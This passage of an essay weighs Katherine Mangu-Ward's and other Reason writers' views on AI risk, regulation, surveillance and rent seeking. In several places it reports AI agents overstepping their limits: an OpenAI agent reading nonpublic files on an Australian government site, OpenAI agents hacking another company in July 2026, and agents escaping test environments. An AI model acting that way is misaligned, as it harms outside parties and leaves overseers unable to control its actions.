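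Robby Soave wrote about the subject in Reason that September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Some people, including Elon Musk, called the alarm a "psyop," meaning a manufactured panic. Mangu-Ward's 2015 article had cited Musk's own alarm about AI.

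Soave rejected that theory but thought the doomers were wrong. He granted that most people would want the companies to stop if the risk were really 10 percent, but he asked how anyone had arrived at the number and whether they had accounted for the lives a superintelligence might save. He also suspected marketing, and compared Anthropic's calls for regulation with Meta's support for social media rules that might protect its lead. His question about the number is a good one, since Hubinger had offered the figure as a personal belief. Marketing is a less likely motive for Coxon, who had just left the company and was publicly calling its behavior irresponsible.

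In October, Tosin Akintola argued in Reason that people shouldn't blame AI companies for what hackers do with their products. The main example was an attack on South Korean banks by a hacker who used Anthropic's Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Akintola also discussed an OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government website and read nonpublic files, and a lawsuit against OpenAI in California over unauthorized access to computers. The Australian case differs from the bank attack, in which a criminal chose to misuse a tool, because the company's own agent intruded. Akintola conceded that a lack of malicious intent "doesn't excuse negligence," which leaves room for a good deal of liability. Akintola objected more firmly to new federal powers, such as a proposed law that would let the government shut down powerful AI systems.

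Reason has taken the unpopular side on data centers. Christian Britschgi noted in August 2026 that 62 percent of people in one poll would oppose an AI data center in their community, which made data centers less welcome than nuclear power plants. Opponents often say that a center uses as much power as 50,000 homes. Britschgi replied that homes use little power compared with industry, and that the same amount sounds less impressive when described as the consumption of one steel plant. Data centers also spare people from keeping a hot, noisy computer at home. These points are true, but a person can use Google from a data center in another state and consistently oppose having one next door. Ari Shtein, in a June article listed in Reason's *Artificial Intelligence Archives*, addressed the more serious complaint about electricity bills and recommended producing more energy instead of halting construction.

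These are the writers' arguments, and editing them doesn't mean Mangu-Ward shares them. Her own latest known statement on AI is a signed column from July 2, 2026, Reason's *No one can control the future* (2026). It criticizes Sanders for proposing that the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax in the form of shares. A government fund would hold the shares, have seats on the companies' boards and be able to block their decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that he introduced the bill on June 18. Reason had been attacking the plan since the start of June, beginning with *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). The Roundtable discussed nationalizing AI on June 8, but Mangu-Ward isn't listed as a speaker on that episode.

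Sanders had argued that the public should own part of AI because it was built on everyone's books, art and code. Mangu-Ward called this the worst idea he had ever had. "Influence does not create ownership," she answered, though she admitted that AI companies' use of other people's work invites scrutiny. She could have strengthened her reply by adding that, if the companies do owe something to writers and artists, shares held by the Treasury are an odd way to pay them. She also criticized the Trump administration, complaining that it had already taken about 10 percent of Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, so that federal ownership had begun to feel normal.

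The rest of her case is about prediction. In the 2010s, she wrote, many serious people thought Facebook's dominance would last unless Washington stepped in. The share of teenagers using Facebook then fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022, and in November 2025 a federal court found that the government had not proved its monopoly case against Meta, Facebook's parent. If Washington had turned Facebook into a regulated utility, it might have made that dominance permanent. The ruling supports her argument better than the fall in teenage use does, because people who leave Facebook can move to Instagram, which Meta also owns. Her argument is also stronger against Sanders's vetoes than against his fund. Officials have to know where the technology is going to block a company's decisions well, but they don't have to know which companies will succeed for a fund to hold shares in several.

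Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by Del Schlangen, attacked a different Sanders bill in November, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw.

The socialist case for public ownership rests on the harm AI may do as well as on who wrote the books. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) pointed out that tech executives themselves predict devastating effects on people's livelihoods, and said they can hardly complain of unfairness if the public then takes a share of their companies. Mangu-Ward's reply about ownership doesn't address that argument. She would presumably answer, as she did in 2015, that people will find new jobs nobody can yet imagine.

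## What she has said about AI risk and regulation in interviews

Mangu-Ward set out her views on AI most fully in April 2024, when she discussed the AI issue with Juliette Sellgren on The Great Antidote (2024). Her 2023 interview with Roger Ream, TFAS's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Exploring the Future of AI*, spends only about two minutes on AI despite its title. Ream asked whether she was ready to hand the writing and editing of Reason to ChatGPT. "Absolutely, yes," she joked, before calling it a fledgling technology that was too eager to oblige and would tell people believable untruths. Until somebody fixed that, she thought, journalism would still need humans. A year later she was asking ChatGPT what ordinary people think, where this weakness matters less because common opinions don't have to be true.

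She told Sellgren that on AI she was "a dilettante and an amateur," but she claimed some expertise on the relationship between the state and innovation, and said many of the current questions about AI were really about that relationship. That is a fair description of her strengths, but the two subjects are hard to separate, because how strictly a government should regulate AI depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which she says she can't judge.

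### The cost of fear

Mangu-Ward calls herself a techno-optimist, someone who thinks new technology has mostly improved life and will probably continue to. She aligned herself with Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," partly because it names writers she already admired, including Deirdre McCloskey and Virginia Postrel. She said the inclusion of those writers got her about 80 percent of the way to agreeing with it.

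Andreessen has interests of his own. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology policy at Techdirt, argued in June 2026 that the politics of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had always been about access and power. On a 2024 podcast, the two investors had explained their support for Donald Trump as a defense of "little tech." Masnick pointed out that Andreessen sat on Meta's board and that the pair had spent much of the podcast complaining that Joe Biden wouldn't meet them. Mangu-Ward looks for self-interest in people who warn about AI, and investors who tell the public not to worry deserve the same scrutiny, although none of this refutes the manifesto.

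Mangu-Ward's main argument is about opportunity cost, the benefit people give up when they choose one course over another. If people can tell a story about AI going badly, she said, they should also tell one about it going well, and then weigh the two. Her own hopeful story is about office work, where she expects AI to take over the parts of jobs that people hate or do badly, such as routine writing and tax accounting paperwork. She also imagined a personal AI tutor replacing an hour with a mediocre teacher and 37 children, though she said the technology wasn't ready yet. If fear delays these uses, the loss is easy to leave out of the comparison because nobody sees it.

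She acknowledged that this method has limits. She said people probably won't get the odds right, and that anyone, including communists, can paint an attractive picture.

She also considered the possibility that AI could be catastrophic. Effective altruism began as a critique of philanthropy, arguing that donors should fund bed nets rather than the opera, and some of its followers now work on threats to human survival. Mangu-Ward said she was the person least equipped to judge whether machines would one day "consume all of our molecules." But she took seriously the view that even a very small chance of annihilation deserves attention, and that people should ask whether they can reduce it now. She had little faith in anyone's answers and thought many who claimed to have one were "full of beans." Even so, she conceded much more than she had in her 2015 cover story.

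The concession matters because Mangu-Ward's method can favor either side, depending on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for 200 years, and a one-year delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Even without counting the lives at stake, the delay would give up one year of benefits and save two on average. If it cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would save a fifth of a year and, again without counting lives, wouldn't be worth it.

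Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ibrahim (2026), in *Half the public wants to pause AI*, used this to argue against regulation, asking why government should be any better at measuring catastrophic risk than the companies, which struggle to do it. That is a reasonable question for a regulator who claims to know the odds, but the same ignorance is a problem for anyone who says it is safe to go ahead.

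### Nuclear power

Mangu-Ward uses nuclear power as an example of fear doing harm. She said society had seen the bomb and a few horrible accidents. It thought it understood the value of electricity "too cheap to meter," but it feared the accidents more and restricted the technology until it had practically strangled it. She called this a critical error because people underestimated the value of cheap, clean energy and forgot that safety technology would improve too. She advised against repeating the mistake with AI, warning that guardrails sound innocent but can lead somewhere "much darker."

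Much of this is persuasive. When a country doesn't build reactors, it burns more coal and gas, and the resulting deaths from air pollution never make the news the way a meltdown does. But "too cheap to meter" was an official's prediction from the 1950s, and regulation accounts for only part of nuclear power's decline. Construction costs and competition from cheap gas also held it back.

A bigger problem with the nuclear comparison is that an AI disaster might be irreversible. Reactors became safer partly because accidents were limited enough for engineers to study them and change their designs. Nate Soares told Yascha Mounk, host of the podcast The Good Fight, that superintelligence, an AI better than the best human at every mental task, would most likely kill everyone. If he is right, nobody would be left to learn from the first serious accident. Chilson's demand for extraordinary evidence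 addresses how likely the disaster is, but it doesn't make nuclear power a good guide to what to do if the disaster is possible.

The comparison works better for damage that people can find and repair. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) recalled one such case, in which swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. People can learn from an incident like that, and heavy rules written in a panic might well do more harm than good. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argued that fear of superintelligence was already doing similar harm by making AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few companies.

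Mangu-Ward was also doubtful because she thought that people had overstated the dangers of global warming and nuclear weapons, and that much of the effort to prevent them was wasted or counterproductive. She admitted that many people would disagree. Decades without a nuclear war could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that some of the precautions worked.

### "It's not different"

Mangu-Ward thinks people are wrong to say that AI is different, as they were when they said it of every earlier technology. She thinks people get used to the technologies of their youth and forget the gains. Office workers hate email, for example, but forget how hard it once was to get a message to a group. She also thinks people are bad at predicting which harms a technology will bring, so they are unlikely to prevent the right ones. She added that people have always believed the world was ending.

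The history supports her up to a point, but AI helps people design its successors, which email never did. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The wait would be pointless if the models weren't useful for that research. If each generation of AI speeds up the next, people may not have the decades they had to get used to earlier inventions. Mangu-Ward had seen a mild version of this with the image programs Reason used for the AI issue.

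Sellgren suggested, as a partial answer, that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, however fast it improves. That is a good reason to expect jobs to change more gradually than the technology does. Slow adoption gives less protection against AI agents that act on their own, since the company that OpenAI's agents hacked in July hadn't chosen to adopt them.

Mangu-Ward also thinks experience makes people less eager to regulate. Comparing AI to guns, she said that an ordinary progressive who favors gun control will almost always come away from a trip to a shooting range thinking the fear was overstated. Likewise, she said, people who notice that Gmail already finishes their sentences will see that AI isn't so scary.

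She offered no data for either claim. An afternoon of supervised shooting at a range shows that a gun can be safe in careful hands, which most supporters of gun control already accept, and people learn very little about superintelligence from Gmail's suggestions. In the Quinnipiac poll that Sanders cites, 74 percent of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, at a time when chatbots were already ordinary tools. That doesn't disprove her claim, because regular users might still worry less than other people. But the people who build AI know it best, and some of them are frightened, as she went on to say herself.

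### Surveillance

Mangu-Ward called one of her two main worries "the Ron Bailey concern," after Reason's science correspondent. Governments already collect huge amounts of information about people, but until recently they didn't have enough staff to go through it, which gave people some privacy. She said this protection was about to disappear because AI can do the sorting, and she pointed to China's treatment of the Uyghurs as a sign of what governments would do. She thought Bailey was right to be extremely worried, and she wasn't sure how to solve the problem.

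This is hard to reconcile with her claim that AI is not different. By her own account, a limit that protected people in an age of heavy surveillance is going away, and getting used to the technology won't bring it back.

Sellgren wondered whether governments would be too clumsy to use AI well. Mangu-Ward agreed that they would be clumsy but called this "the coldest comfort." She said a state that needs 20 years to replace the tax agency's computers will also waste the good uses of AI and may hurt people by carrying out good intentions badly.

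A later dispute in the United States gives a concrete example of what worries her. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had sought assurances that the government wouldn't use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government had refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September an appeals court upheld the designation. A libertarian would hope that private companies could check the state by refusing to help with surveillance, but that check is weak if the state can punish them for refusing.

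### Frightened developers and Sam Altman

AI gave Mangu-Ward pause mainly because some of the people building it seemed scared of it. She said she didn't care at all what Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought about the dangers, because he knew nothing about the subject. She thought the fears of people building AI were worth listening to, though not the final word.

Sellgren asked whether these executives might be warning about AI so that they could write the rules for their competitors. Mangu-Ward said people should always be alert for rent seeking, which means making money through favorable rules instead of better products. She was thinking particularly of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told Congress that it might need to regulate companies like his for safety. He was "absolutely scathing" when people accused him of rent seeking. She thought such defensiveness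 suggested the charge might be true, but it is a poor test because an honest person would resent the accusation too.

Her reason for thinking that rent seeking wasn't the whole story is better. Companies usually ask for regulation once they have a lead to protect, as Facebook did, and in 2024 AI was so new that nobody had a secure position. This argument is weaker now because the leading companies are larger and their proposals more detailed. Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed Google's plan for an industry-based body, overseen by a federal agency, to regulate the most advanced AI. Walker is Google's president of global affairs. In Gibson Dunn's *Jane Horvath Quoted in Bloomberg Law* (2026), Horvath, a partner at the law firm, said a monitoring body with a narrow mandate could help, but licensing and mandatory audits would build "a moat." Some supporters of regulation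 share the concern. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying no rules were needed but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

The evidence that the fear is sincere has also grown. Evan Hubinger agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. According to Reason's *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026), he explicitly denied that this was a marketing stunt. Warnings like theirs are more credible than an executive's request for rules that would also bind his rivals.

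The executives' own warnings are harder to interpret. In September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies much as bank examiners work inside banks. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Tosin Akintola was unimpressed in Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026), noting that Anthropic was preparing to go public and doubting that the evaluators could be neutral, since bank examiners work for the government. Barrett thought the executives were misdirecting the public by talking as if they were mere witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. On the left, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, took a view closer to Mangu-Ward's and rejected the idea that the alarm was merely an exaggeration that helped Big Tech.

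Since then the companies have done some of what Akintola's headline suggested. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in safety tests. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is short, but it sets Anthropic back without burdening its competitors, so rent seeking is a poor explanation for it.

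Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quoted Sanders as saying that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them continue. He wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Mangu-Ward heard similar fears in 2024 and still recommended humility about making laws. She discussed the subject again on the Roundtable of September 14, 2026. According to Reason's summary, *Is AI really an existential threat?* (2026), the hosts debated a slowdown and asked whether regulation would reduce real risks or just protect the biggest companies. The summary doesn't give her individual view.

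### What she would do instead

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that she tries never to say the free market will take care of a problem, because that makes the market sound like a god who will step in. The market is just people, she said, and they still have to make good choices. She wanted users to try AI and use it responsibly, and companies to design and release it responsibly. She said the public should then forgive them when they "screw up." Her example was Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of a multiethnic German army when people asked for World War II soldiers.

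It is right to forgive a mistake like that, because it embarrassed Google, hurt few people and was easy to correct. It is harder to know whether companies can also be trusted with a model that could do enormous damage. In a debate that Liron Shapira hosted on banning superintelligence, the physicist Max Tegmark wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration for AI. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said he didn't think OpenAI, Anthropic or their main rivals would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government.

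OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives Ball some support. But a company can hold back a model only if it notices the danger in time, and a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.
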